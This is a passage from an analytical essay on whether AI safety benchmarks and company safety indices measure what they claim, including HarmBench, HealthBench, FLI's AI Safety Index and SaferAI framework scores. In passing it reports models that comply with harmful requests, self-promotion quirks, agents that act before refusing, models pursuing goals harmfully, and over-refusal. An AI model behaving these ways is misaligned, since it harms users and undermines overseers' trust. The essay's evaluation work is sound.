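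*Benchmark^2* uses a version of this test for capability. It assumes that a larger model should do better than a smaller one from the same family, and lowers a benchmark's rating each time the smaller model gets a question right that the larger one gets wrong. ARC, a set of science questions, had the best result of 15 benchmarks, 0.87 out of 1, but the lowest Discriminability Score, 0.11. Some of ARC's good result may come from easy questions that both models answer correctly. Still, the two measures correlate at only about 0.18 across the 15 benchmarks, so how widely a benchmark spreads models is a poor guide to whether it puts them in the expected order.

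The Gemma-3 models show that size can't define the groups for a safety test. But a researcher can create a difference by altering a copy of a model, while keeping its general capability much the same. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that writes scenarios to measure how often a model shows a chosen behaviour. Anthropic tested it by comparing its ordinary Claude models with versions instructed to show one of ten quirks. The tool separated the two versions for nine quirks. The exception was self-promotion, and a manual review found that ordinary Claude promoted itself about as often as the altered version.

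The failure on the tenth quirk therefore came from a fault in the groups and doesn't necessarily show a fault in the tool. The review is weaker evidence than a check beforehand would have been, because it came after the result. Models explicitly told to misbehave are also an easy case, so separating them doesn't show that Bloom can detect smaller differences between two released models.

### Medical answers with one planted error

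Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Fail*, ran known-groups tests on rubrics for medical answers. They began with 1,000 correct answers, each paired with a plausible but false one. Many of the correct answers referred to a study that the reader couldn't see, while the false ones rarely did, so a rubric might have separated them by that difference. The researchers removed these pairs and kept the other 490.

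Three AI graders scored the answers with rubrics that ranged from one generic list to detailed items for each question. The measure was within-pair AUROC, which is the share of pairs in which the correct answer scored higher, counting ties as half. Detailed rubrics worked best, partly because the model that wrote them had information about the correct answer. On the hardest pairs, their AUROC was 0.792. Without the items that checked specific facts, it fell to 0.662 and ties rose from 3.6% to 39%.

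The researchers then used HealthBench, an OpenAI benchmark whose rubrics physicians wrote. OpenAI's o3 answered 500 questions. Without reference to the rubric, another model planted a single error in copies of the answers, such as a wrong dose or a drug that the patient should not take. Twelve reviewers, most of them doctors or medical students, looked at 117 pairs of original and altered answers. In 80.3% of their reviews, they judged that the error would change the diagnosis or treatment.

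HealthBench's AUROC was 0.599, so the original answer scored higher than the altered one only about 20 percentage points more often than it scored lower. The most common result was a tie. HealthBench Professional, a version for clinicians' tasks, did little better than chance. Among the errors the rubrics missed most often were wrong doses and wrong numerical thresholds, which the reviewers agreed mattered. A rubric can penalise an error only if one of its items covers that fact, and its author can't foresee every wrong dose.

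HealthBench may still be a fair measure of how complete or helpful an answer is. The planted errors are artificial, so the results may not apply exactly to mistakes that models make themselves. But a user can't infer from a high HealthBench score that a model's answers are free of dangerous errors.

Farrow and colleagues also tried checking each claim in an answer against search results. In 380 pairs that the rubric had scored as ties, this caught about 78% of the planted errors. However, it also flagged claims in 55.3% of the original answers. Nobody had verified those answers, so some of the flags may have been correct. A known-groups test has to look at both groups, because a checker that flags every claim would catch every planted error.

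### Financial reports of different quality

*FinProBench* includes a known-groups test in its process for writing rubrics. At one of three gates, evaluators use the rubric to score a human professional's report alongside degraded or AI-written alternatives. To pass, the rubric must pick out real differences in quality and give no credit for superficial compliance.

Each task's rubric comes from the human report it then scores, so a human win is, as the paper acknowledges, "close to tautological". The paper therefore uses the gate only as a check on internal consistency. For its main comparison, it uses rubrics based on other professional documents of the same type. Across 20 tasks, the human reports averaged 73.7 out of 100 and three AI agents averaged 70.3, 70.2 and 69.6, with overlapping confidence intervals. The human report had the highest score on eight tasks and Anthropic's Claude Code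 on seven.

This comparison is fairer but harder to interpret, because nobody had established independently that the human reports were better. The small gap could mean that the rubrics miss important differences, or that the agents' work was nearly as good. Testing the rubrics on reports that researchers have deliberately made worse avoids this ambiguity, provided that someone other than the rubric's author chooses the faults.

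### How much each result should change a reader's mind

Bayes' theorem gives a way to compare these kinds of evidence. Suppose a reader starts with a 50% probability that a rubric is valid for a stated use. The percentages in the two middle columns below are invented.

| Result | Valid rubrics with this result | Invalid rubrics with this result | Probability that the rubric is valid |
|---|---|---|---|
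| Scores show spread | 95% | 80% | 54% |
| Scores show no spread | 5% | 20% | 20% |
| Passes a known-groups test | 80% | 10% | 89% |
| Fails a known-groups test | 20% | 90% | 18% |

For the first row, the calculation is

0.5 × 0.95 / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.80) = 0.54

A spread of scores barely changes the probability that a rubric is valid, because invalid rubrics produce one nearly as often as valid rubrics do, and coin flips can produce one too. Passing a known-groups test, which checks whether the rubric separates systems already known to differ in safety, is stronger evidence because few invalid rubrics pass.

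That advantage depends on a well-designed test. If the two groups also differed in capability, answer length and many other ways, perhaps 60% of invalid rubrics would pass. Passing would then raise the probability that a rubric is valid to only 57%, hardly more than a spread of scores would.

### Tests that every system passes

In the table, a lack of spread is stronger evidence against a rubric than spread is in its favour, assuming the rated systems differ in safety. If they are all equally safe, a valid rubric should give them about the same score, and Akhtar and colleagues accept that saturation can be a sign that models have mastered a task.

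A minimum safety standard can be valid even when everything tested meets it. Every smoke alarm on sale may pass a test with real smoke, perhaps because manufacturers can't sell the ones that fail. The test is useless for choosing between alarms, but it can still be a valid check that an alarm works. Similarly, a regulator might require every model to refuse requests for help with making a nerve agent, and would be pleased if they all did, even though the scores would then have no spread.

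A perfect score is good evidence of a low failure rate only if the test has enough items. If a model passes all 100 independent items on a test, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence. With 3,000 items, the limit is about 0.1%. Two models with perfect scores on the 100-item test could therefore fail at very different rates when used by millions of people.

A broken test can also pass every system, for instance if its grader marks every response as safe. To rule this out, a tester needs to include a system that should fail. For refusals, the "abliterated" models described earlier could serve, once a separate check confirms that they comply with harmful requests. If the abliterated models also pass, the released models' perfect scores are no evidence that those models refuse.

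## What AI safety benchmark scores track

Researchers with scores for many models can run known-groups tests. They can also look for another property that ranks the models in the same order, which in 2024 was often general capability.

### Safetywashing

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, use the word in their title for presenting gains in capability as progress on safety. To see which benchmarks leave room for this, they measured how closely each one followed general capability:

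1. They collected 26 chat models' scores on 12 capability benchmarks, such as school mathematics and medical questions, and rescaled each benchmark to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1.
2. Principal component analysis gave them the weighted sum of the 12 scores on which the models differed most. This sum, the capability score, accounted for 70.8% of the variance.
3. They turned each safety benchmark so that a higher score meant a safer model, and calculated the Spearman correlation between safety scores and capability scores.

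The Spearman correlation compares ranks. Without ties, it is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. If five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on capability and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 on safety, Σd² is 4 and ρ is 1 − 24/120 = 0.8.

| Benchmark | What a high score should mean | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
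| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats demographic groups alike in decisions | 0.33 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Keeps refusing under attack | −0.31 |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
| WMDP (biosecurity) | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

Since the capability score captures 70.8% of the variance, a typical capability benchmark correlates with it at about √0.708, or 0.84. ETHICS and TruthfulQA therefore tracked capability almost as closely as a typical capability benchmark does. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks tracked capability closely. They treated correlations below 0.40 as low, but with only 26 models, an observed correlation of 0.40 is compatible with a true value from about 0 to 0.7.

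Sometimes the scoring formula alone determines how closely a score tracks accuracy. A model is well calibrated if its reported confidence matches how often it is right. One common measure, the Brier score, is the sum of the squared calibration error and a second term that shrinks as answers become more accurate. Suppose one model is right 95% of the time and always reports 95% confidence, while another is right 60% of the time and always reports 60%. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the second term gives them Brier scores of 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475 and 0.60 × 0.40 = 0.24. Ren and colleagues found that, across chat models, accuracy had a correlation of 0.96 with the Brier score but only 0.20 with a measure of calibration error alone.

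A benchmark can correlate highly with capability and still measure safety. More capable models may really be more truthful, and newer models have often had both more training and more safety work, so capability and safety could rise together even if neither caused the other. But a developer could raise the score on such a benchmark just by training a larger model, so a higher score is poor evidence of safety work.

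A low correlation with capability proves even less, because a rubric that scored models by the letters of their names would also have a correlation near zero. If the correlation is strongly negative, capability predicts the score as well as it would with an equally strong positive correlation, but in the opposite direction. Ren and colleagues don't count WMDP as open to safetywashing, because a developer can't improve a model's WMDP score by making the model more capable.

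### Benchmarks that share a label

The models in *Safetywashing* are now old; Llama-3 70B was among the most capable. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, a September 2026 study of 53 models and 56 benchmarks, tests more broadly whether two benchmarks that share a concept, such as two tests of refusal, rank models more similarly than two that don't. The researchers correlated the model rankings for every pair of benchmarks, then compared the pairs that share a concept with the rest. They dropped four benchmarks on which the best model barely beat the median one, and four whose rankings seemed to depend on how models formatted their answers.

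Among the remaining 48, tests of reasoning agreed with one another, but they agreed about as well with tests of knowledge, which is convergent evidence with little discriminant evidence. Many safety tests lacked even convergent evidence. Correlations between two tests of refusal, of safety detection or of bias were often close to zero or negative. Tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability tests than with each other, although the correlation with capability was negative for privacy and unsafe behaviour.

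Whether two benchmarks share a scoring format predicted the correlation between their results better than whether they are meant to measure the same concept. The researchers regressed the correlation between each pair of tests of reasoning, comprehension and refusal on whether the tests share a concept and whether they share a format (multiple choice, free text matched to a set answer, or free text scored by an AI judge). The coefficient was 0.275 for format and 0.138 for concept. When they distinguished only between AI judges and everything else, the format coefficient rose to 0.526 and the concept coefficient fell to about zero. A multiple-choice version of a refusal test grouped with other multiple-choice tests rather than with the refusal tests that use AI judges.

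A safety benchmark can be mislabelled. BBQ is meant to test social bias, but its accuracy score correlated more strongly with reasoning tests than with other bias tests, by 0.15 on average (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.23). One item says that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The correct answer is that the passage doesn't give enough information to tell. A biased model might choose John, but so might a model that reasons badly. Companies often report BBQ as their only bias result when they release a model. The same check supported the label of OR-Bench, which tests for over-refusal, meaning the refusal of harmless requests that look harmful.

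These patterns also held when the researchers analysed models from before and after October 2024 separately. However, the study covers only single-turn tests, and the researchers had to assign the concepts themselves because many benchmarks define theirs loosely. They also caution that safety concepts may have several dimensions, so weak correlations don't necessarily mean the tests are bad. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) goes further and calls validity across safety benchmarks an ill-posed question, since each targets different harms. That is a reasonable defence of the individual benchmarks, but it also means that if two refusal tests measure different things, a scorecard's publisher can't present either score as a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests in general.

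Scores on tests of refusal and over-refusal tend to move in opposite directions. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) analysed eight safety benchmarks and found that two tests of refusal, HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, ranked 134 models similarly, with a correlation of 0.89. Both correlated negatively, between −0.67 and −0.77, with the hard version of OR-Bench, which tests over-refusal. A single factor explained 47% of the variance across the eight benchmarks, and three factors explained 77%.

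An unweighted average hides this trade-off. Five of the eight benchmarks test refusal of harmful requests and one tests over-refusal. A model that refused everything would score about 100% on the five and 0% on the over-refusal benchmark, for an average of about 83% over the six. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues named the three factors (refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm) from the pattern of correlations. They say that serious safety claims would need further evidence, including evidence on whether the scores predict anything.

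### What the HarmBench score combines

HELM Safety, a scorecard from Stanford University, averages scores from five benchmarks. Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) asked in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, an October audit, whether the HELM Safety scores could reflect one tendency to refuse harmful requests. Four of the five benchmarks might measure that tendency, but the average pass rate on three of them was between 92% and 94%. Only HarmBench, with an average of 67%, separated the models well enough to study.

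The audit used 81 models' results on 398 HarmBench items: 199 direct harmful requests, 99 harmful requests placed in a longer context, and 100 requests for copyrighted text. Two AI judges had rated each answer on a five-point scale, and Stewart and colleagues counted an answer as a pass only if both gave it the top rating.

They analysed the results with item response theory, which estimates hidden traits of the models and properties of the items together. In a common version with one trait, the probability that a model passes an item is

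P(pass) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the model's level of the trait, b is the item's difficulty and a is how sharply the item separates models above and below that difficulty. If HarmBench measures one tendency, one θ per model should be enough to predict its results.

To test this, they hid 20% of the results, fitted the formula to the rest and predicted the hidden ones, repeating this with five random splits. Their best one-trait version gave the actual results an average probability of about 72% (a geometric mean, calculated from its reported error). A version with separate traits for direct, contextual and copyright items gave them 77% and did better in every split.

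The copyright trait correlated less with the other two traits (0.45 and 0.60) than they did with each other (0.79). Whether a model reproduces a song lyric depends largely on what it memorised in training. Copyright items make up a quarter of the test, so a model that went from failing them all to passing them all would gain 25 points without refusing one more dangerous request. The average gap between closed and open models was only slightly larger, at 27 points.

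Without the copyright items, two traits still predicted better than one in every split, but only slightly, at about 76% versus 75%. The evidence against a single score is therefore much stronger for HarmBench as HELM uses it than for its dangerous requests alone.

Stewart and colleagues also checked whether a model's developer affected its results after accounting for its overall score. They grouped 21 OpenAI and 11 Anthropic models by estimated refusal ability and compared only models in the same group. On 13 of the 398 items, one company's models still passed significantly more often than the other's. When the researchers matched models separately on direct, contextual and copyright items, only one such item remained.

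Two models can reach the same total by doing well on different kinds of item, and comparing them by total will then show unexplained differences between their developers. Real differences between the companies could also contribute, because the separate matching might hide them. The sample is small, and models from one company share much of their training, so they aren't independent cases. The audit also depends on HELM's two AI judges, and HarmBench's original scoring method might have given different results.

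All of this is consistent with the 0.89 correlation between HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, because two scores can rank models in nearly the same order even if each combines several behaviours. Their agreement helps a buyer who wants a rough overall ranking, but not one who needs to know how a model responds to requests about chemical weapons.

### The same answers under five scorers

*Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, a November 2026 study, examined five benchmarks that all take their categories of harm from AI providers' usage policies. It split each benchmark into a set of prompts and a scorer, meaning the judge model together with its instructions, rubric and threshold. Thirteen open models answered every prompt once, and all five scorers judged every answer. This gave 25 combinations of prompt set and scorer, five of which were the original benchmarks.

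The choice of scorer could greatly change the result. ForbiddenQuestions' own scorer rated 97% of the answers to its prompts unsafe. StrongREJECT's scorer rated about 45% of the same answers unsafe, and JailbreakBench's about 12%. ForbiddenQuestions counts almost any attempt to answer as unsafe, while JailbreakBench requires specific harmful details.

The researchers calculated how much a model's unsafe rate varied when they changed the scorer and kept the prompt set fixed, and vice versa. The median standard deviation was 15.5 percentage points across scorers and 9.9 across prompt sets. But the scorer mattered more for only eight of the 13 models, and the researchers treat the difference as suggestive.

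Rankings were stable at the extremes. Gemma-2 stayed among the three safest models under every combination the researchers ranked, and two abliterated models stayed among the four least safe. In the middle, a model fine-tuned for finance moved across nine of the 13 positions. A scorecard can separate abliterated models from ordinary ones and still be unreliable for ranking models of middling safety, which buyers are often comparing.

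Agreement also depended on the type of harm. For each of ten categories, the researchers compared two average correlations: one between different benchmarks' rankings for that category, and one between that category and others within the same benchmark. The first should be higher if the category means the same thing in every benchmark. It was higher for four of the ten categories, all by small margins, including fraud (0.84 against 0.81). For privacy it was far lower (0.29 against 0.69), and results were similar for political campaigning and for hate, harassment and violence.

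The prompts that caused the most disagreement suggest why. If a model explains how data breaches expose private information, some scorers count the explanation as harmful, while others look for instructions someone could follow. The study doesn't show whether the judge model or the rubric contributes more to the disagreement, because it always changed them together. It also matched categories by name, so "privacy" may cover different requests in different benchmarks.

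Such disagreement begins when people write the benchmarks. According to *Between Rigor and Reality* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026), *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 94% disclosed uncertainty about their items' labels. But comparisons between models seldom allow for uncertainty of any kind. Ulurmak and Kurban report that only 16% of the 445 language-model benchmarks reviewed by Andrew Bean and colleagues (2025) used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results.

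Li and colleagues also interviewed five people who had built safety benchmarks. Those in industry said they relied on red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave), user logs and feedback for their own products, rather than published benchmarks. Five interviews are too few to show how common this is.

### The Artificial Analysis Safety Index

On December 1, 2026, the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis launched a Safety Index covering 56 models. According to Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026), the index combines five evaluations. Four use public benchmarks (FORTRESS, CyberSecEval, Iris Safety and OR-Bench), and the company developed the fifth to test whether models still refuse under common attack techniques.

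The index's name is much broader than what it measures, which is how well a model refuses harmful requests while still answering harmless ones of the same type. The company drew up a list of five risk areas with NVIDIA and Microsoft, and the first version of the index covers parts of two: offensive hacking, and content about self-harm, child safety and weapons such as chemical and biological ones. Later versions are meant to cover data protection, bias, and deception or sycophancy towards users. The launch article opens with recent incidents in which models pursued a goal persistently and caused harm along the way, but a refusal test doesn't measure that behaviour.

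The company says it limited the index to harms that nearly everyone condemns, and left out areas where the right response depends on judgement or context. This is a good reason for the narrow scope, and the crossed evaluation supports it, since its scorers disagreed most about privacy and political campaigning. The company also calls the index a starting point.

The index is a weighted mean of the share of harmful requests a model refuses and the share of harmless requests it answers, with more weight on refusals. Without the second share, a model that refused everything would rank first. The company says it gives refusals more weight because the harms are so serious.

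The weighting can change the ranking and the spread. *FORTRESS* (2025) published a risk score and an over-refusal score, each out of 100, for an earlier generation of models. The table subtracts each score from 100 and averages the results using two different weightings. This is only an illustration, since a risk score isn't a refusal rate and the 80% weight is invented.

| Model | 100 − risk | 100 − over-refusal | Equal weights | 80% weight on risk |
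|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 78.3 | 94.8 | 86.6 | 81.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.9 | 78.2 | 82.1 | 84.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 33.7 | 98.6 | 66.2 | 46.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 22.0 | 99.9 | 60.9 | 37.5 |

With equal weights, o1 comes first and the scores span 26 points. Raising the weight on risk to 80% puts Claude first and widens the span to 47 points, although no model has changed its behaviour. Claude overtakes o1 when the weight on risk reaches about 69%.

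Another source of spread is the way the company runs the models. It tests proprietary models through their developers' own endpoints, the services that customers use, which may include filters that block a request before or after the model sees it. It runs open-weight models on its own hardware without safety classifiers. If a model refuses a share r of harmful requests and a filter catches a share c of the rest, then

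refusal rate at the endpoint = r + (1 − r) × c

Suppose two identical models each refuse 80% of harmful requests. If one sits behind a filter that catches half of the rest, its measured refusal rate is 90%. The filter may also block some harmless requests, which would offset part of the gain.

This set-up could explain part of the gap between proprietary and open-weight models, and some of the differences among proprietary models if their classifiers vary. It can't explain differences among the open-weight models, which all ran without classifiers. Suppose half the models are proprietary, scores within each group have a standard deviation of 10 points, and classifiers add 10 points to every proprietary model's score. The overall variance is then 10² + 10²/4 = 125, and the classifiers account for 20% of it. If they added 20 points, they would account for half.

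Artificial Analysis says its method simulates how a motivated actor could use each model. Such an actor has to get past the provider's filters to misuse a proprietary model, but can download an open-weight model and run it without filters. The comparison is therefore fair for judging the risk of misuse, and it should include the filters' effects. It is less suitable for judging how well a developer trained its model to refuse, or for a company that plans to run an open-weight model behind its own filter.

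Ubicloud, a cloud provider, made the opposite choice in its own comparison of models. It leaves out prompts that a provider's filter blocks before the model sees them and reports them separately. This avoids crediting the model for the filter's blocks, but filters probably catch the most blatant requests, which the model might have refused anyway. The proprietary model's score is then based on a harder set of prompts. Running every model on the same prompts with and without a filter would separate the filter's effect from the model's, but usually only a provider can switch off its own filter.

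Open-weight models can score very differently even when run in the same way. Arena, the company behind Chatbot Arena, gave 15 of them 735 harmful requests in a sandbox with no internet access and ran each request five times. 凤凰网's *首份AI智能体安全榜出炉* (2026), a Chinese news report on the results, gives compliance rates from 3.6% for Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small to 44.2% for MiniMax's M3.1 Flash. Counting a request as a failure if the model complied in any of the five runs raised MiniMax's rate to 68.3%. The models were working as agents, and in 29.5% of cases they refused only after taking an action. A benchmark that scored just the final reply would count those cases as refusals.

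## What safety indices of AI companies track

Some scorecards grade AI companies rather than their models. Graders can't test a company with prompts as they would a model, so they work mostly from documents such as safety policies, research papers and news reports. The spread of scores may therefore reflect how much each company publishes as well as how it behaves.

### The AI Safety Index

The fourth edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, grades nine companies. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks from advanced technology, produces the grades as follows:

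1. Its staff collect evidence on 37 items in six domains: Risk Assessment, Current Harms, Safety Frameworks, Existential Safety, Governance and Accountability, and Information Sharing. Most of the evidence is public. The institute also sends each company a survey, which five of the nine answered.
2. Seven outside experts read the evidence and give each company a letter grade in the domains they know best. They decide for themselves how much each item in a domain should count.
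3. The institute turns the letters into numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F. It averages the reviewers' grades within each domain and then averages the six domains.

Because the domains count equally, an item has more influence in a domain with few items. If reviewers weighted all the items in a domain equally, the three items on whistleblowing would make up 12.5% of a company's score (3/4 × 1/6), and the four on safety benchmark results would make up 7.4% (4/9 × 1/6).

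The table gives the overall results, with grades for two of the six domains.

| Company | Score | Grade | Rank | Previous rank | Current Harms | Information Sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | 1 | 1 | B- | B+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | 2 | 2 | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | 3 | 3 | C | B- |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | 4 | 6 | D- | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | 5 | 5 | C- | D |
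| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | 6 | 8 | C- | D |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | 7 | 4 | F | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | 8 | 7 | D- | D- |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | 9 | new | F | D- |

The previous ranks come from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), published that December. Only 0.19 points then separated fourth place from eighth, so small changes could reorder those companies. Only Meta's score rose, by 0.22 points. DeepSeek's score fell the most (0.55), followed by xAI's (0.52). OpenAI's grade dropped from C+ to C because its score fell from 2.31 to 2.28, below the boundary at 2.3.

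Whether a company answered the survey may explain some of these changes. Meta answered it for this edition but not the previous one, and xAI answered it for the previous edition but not this one. Answering is one of the ten items in Information Sharing, and 16 of the survey's questions are about whistleblowing policies, the subject of three of the four governance items. Meta's largest gain was in Information Sharing, from D- to D+. xAI's grades fell furthest in Information Sharing (C to D) and governance (D to F). Both companies' practices may also have changed, and the survey can't explain DeepSeek's fall, because DeepSeek didn't answer it for either edition.

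### Disagreement among the reviewers

The institute keeps individual grades confidential and publishes no measure of how much the reviewers disagreed. The July report doesn't give the number of reviewers who graded each domain, though the previous edition required at least three. It mentions one disagreement, over governance at companies with little public evidence. Some reviewers found "not much to evaluate" at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, while others pointed out that nobody had reported retaliation against whistleblowers there.

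An invented example shows why this matters. Suppose three reviewers grade each domain, and their grades for a company typically differ from the average by 0.7 points, or about two steps on the letter scale. If their errors are independent, the standard error of a company's overall score is

0.7 / √(3 × 6) = 0.16

and that of the difference between two companies is 0.16 × √2, or about 0.23. The gap of 0.69 between Google DeepMind and Meta would then be three standard errors, too large to put down to chance. The gap of 0.27 between OpenAI and Google DeepMind would be little more than one. A reviewer who favours a company in every domain would make the uncertainty greater.

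A rough comparison of editions shows that the Future of Life Institute's index has consistently separated three companies from the rest, but that its order for the others has been unstable. The top three were already in the same order in the July 2025 edition. Across the eight companies in both of the latest editions, the rank correlation is 0.79, but it falls to 0.10 without the top three. Some of this reordering may be real, since the companies had seven months to change. The institute also changed the rubric slightly, adding items on safety incidents and military use, and two reviewers left the panel while one joined.

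### Good practice or good paperwork

The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that its evidence makes it hard to tell poor transparency from poor practice. It can't verify companies' official reports about themselves, so it has to assume they are truthful. It also says it focused on items where it could identify meaningful differences between companies. This is sensible for a comparison, but it means that some of the spread in scores comes from how the items were chosen. The index leaves out security for model weights, the files that contain a trained model, because companies rarely disclose what they spend on it.

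Under Information Sharing, companies earn credit for publishing the instructions they give their models, signing voluntary codes and answering the institute's survey. They also earn credit for endorsing the institute's own October 2025 statement, which calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it is safe. A company could reject that policy and still run its own models carefully.

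Current Harms comes closest to measuring conduct, since it includes benchmark results and reported incidents. The overall ranking follows the Information Sharing grades more closely than the Current Harms grades. No company ranks above one with a higher grade in Information Sharing, but Meta, with a D- in Current Harms, ranks above Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, which both got a C-. This is only a hint that disclosure has more influence on the ranking, because there are nine companies and both domains contribute to the total.

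Reviewers sometimes penalise conduct that contradicts a policy. They considered Meta's whistleblowing policy reasonable but marked the company down for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement. The effect of conduct is harder to see in the Safety Frameworks domain. Anthropic had withdrawn a commitment to pause development unilaterally, and one reviewer said this had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Anthropic's grade in the domain still rose from C+ to B-, and the report describes its framework as the most detailed among the nine companies.

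### Scoring the frontier safety frameworks

A frontier safety framework is a company's published policy for handling catastrophic risks from its most advanced models. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve frameworks on 65 weighted items taken from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Most of the researchers worked at SaferAI, a nonprofit that specialises in AI risk management.

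Each item gets one of seven scores between 0% and 100%, depending on how fully the framework covers it. A commitment worded "we will" scores higher than one worded "we may consider". Total scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that matched the best score on each item would get 54%, so even the highest-scoring companies had left out commitments that their competitors had made.

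Stelling and colleagues score only the framework, so a company that tests its models thoroughly but doesn't commit to doing so in the framework gets no credit for the tests. They chose this partly for fairness, since large companies publish more papers and model reports than small ones. But they recognise that their scores can be too low for a company with strong practices and sparse documents, and too high for one that breaks its promises. xAI, for example, had committed to sharing evaluation results but released Grok 4 without a model card, where developers usually report them.

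The scores also reflect whether a company has made a commitment, regardless of its quality. A company can earn credit for setting a danger threshold even if the threshold is too high to catch a dangerous model in time.

The evidence is better for the narrower question of what companies have promised in writing than for the AI Safety Index. Stelling and colleagues publish the weights, along with a quotation and their reasoning for each of the 780 scores, so readers can check them. They don't publish a measure of agreement between independent scorers. One researcher scored each item first and two others reviewed the results, which makes the scores more consistent but doesn't show how often a new team would reach the same scores.

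### The White House commitments

Sixteen companies made eight voluntary commitments on AI to the White House in 2023 and 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divides these into 30 yes/no items and scores each company on what it had published by the end of 2024. OpenAI met 83.3% of the items and Apple 13.3%.

Two researchers independently scored every item and agreed on 75.6% of the 480 scores. The whole team then settled the disagreements. Since companies met just over half of the items, two scorers guessing at that rate would agree about half the time. Cohen's kappa is therefore roughly (0.756 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.51, about midway between chance and perfect agreement. A company's total over 30 items should be more reliable than its score on any one item.

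The standard deviation of the totals was 19.5 percentage points. If the 30 items had been unrelated, it would have exceeded about 9.1 points only by luck, by the same calculation as for the coin flips. The items clearly share something, perhaps a company's commitment to safety, its size or its habit of publishing. Wang and colleagues used only what companies disclosed themselves, so publishing affects every item, and a score of 0 can simply mean that they found no document. Except for one commitment on public reporting, the companies had not promised to publish this evidence.

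The six highest scores belonged to the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for the safe development of advanced AI. Members averaged 74.4% and the other ten companies 40.7%. This comparison resembles a known-groups test, with membership as the sign of a safer company, but membership was not fully independent of the rubric. Seven companies met an item on sharing information about risks, largely because they belonged to the Forum. Without that item, the 33.7-point gap would still be at least 31 points.

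A bigger problem is that Forum members differ from the other companies in more than safety. They include the largest developers of advanced models, for which the White House wrote the first version of the commitments. Some of the others mainly use models they didn't develop, so a commitment to protect model weights hardly applies to them. The gap shows that members documented more of the practices in the commitments, and it would probably exist even if members and non-members were equally careful.

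Some of the points don't reflect a company's conduct. Eight companies make no audio or image models but still met all four items on labelling AI-generated audio and images, which added 13.3 percentage points to each of their scores. Wang and colleagues gave Meta the point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, even though, as they note, encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The commitment's vague wording offered no clearer standard, so they credited any constructive step, even if the company's other behaviour contradicted it.

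### Comparing two indices

Comparing two indices can provide convergent evidence. The December 2025 edition of the Future of Life Institute's index and the framework scores date from about the same time and cover five of the same companies.

| Company | AI Safety Index | Rank | Framework score | Rank | d | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 | 1 | 34% | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| OpenAI | 2.31 | 2 | 33% | 2 | 0 | 0 |
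| Google DeepMind | 2.08 | 3 | 20% | 4 | −1 | 1 |
| xAI | 1.17 | 4 | 16% | 5 | −1 | 1 |
| Meta | 1.10 | 5 | 21% | 3 | 2 | 4 |

The squared differences add up to 6, so the Spearman correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6 × 6 / (5 × (5² − 1)) = 1 − 36/120 = 0.70

Two unrelated indices would show a correlation of 0.70 or more, as these do, about 12% of the time, because five companies can be ranked in only 120 ways and 14 of those orders give a correlation that high. Small changes in the scores would also change the correlation. If Google DeepMind's framework had scored two percentage points more, it would have overtaken Meta's and the correlation would be 0.90. If Meta had also overtaken xAI on the AI Safety Index, where they were 0.07 points apart, the correlation would be 1.

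The two indices are not independent, because the institute's Safety Frameworks domain uses SaferAI's set of items, though the institute's own reviewers do the grading. Those reviewers gave Google DeepMind a C+, the same grade as Anthropic and OpenAI, but Stelling and colleagues scored Google DeepMind's framework far below those of Anthropic and OpenAI and about level with Meta's. Stelling and colleagues penalised Google DeepMind for phrases such as "may be updated", while the institute's reviewers could choose how much weight to give such wording.

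A correlation with another safety index is also weak evidence if both depend on disclosure. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) explicitly measures disclosure. Of the same five companies, it gave Anthropic 46 points out of 100, Google 41, OpenAI 35, Meta 31 and xAI 14. These scores have a correlation of 0.80 with the AI Safety Index, higher than the 0.70 between the two safety indices. The 0.80 falls to 0.71 when DeepSeek and Alibaba, which the Transparency Index and the AI Safety Index also cover, are included.

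Discriminant evidence would require the AI Safety Index to correlate less with a measure of disclosure than with another measure of safety. In these figures it correlates more with disclosure, but five companies are too few to settle the matter. Two neighbouring companies swapping places in a ranking would account for the difference between 0.70 and 0.80. Openness may also be part of safety, since outsiders can't check precautions that a company keeps secret.

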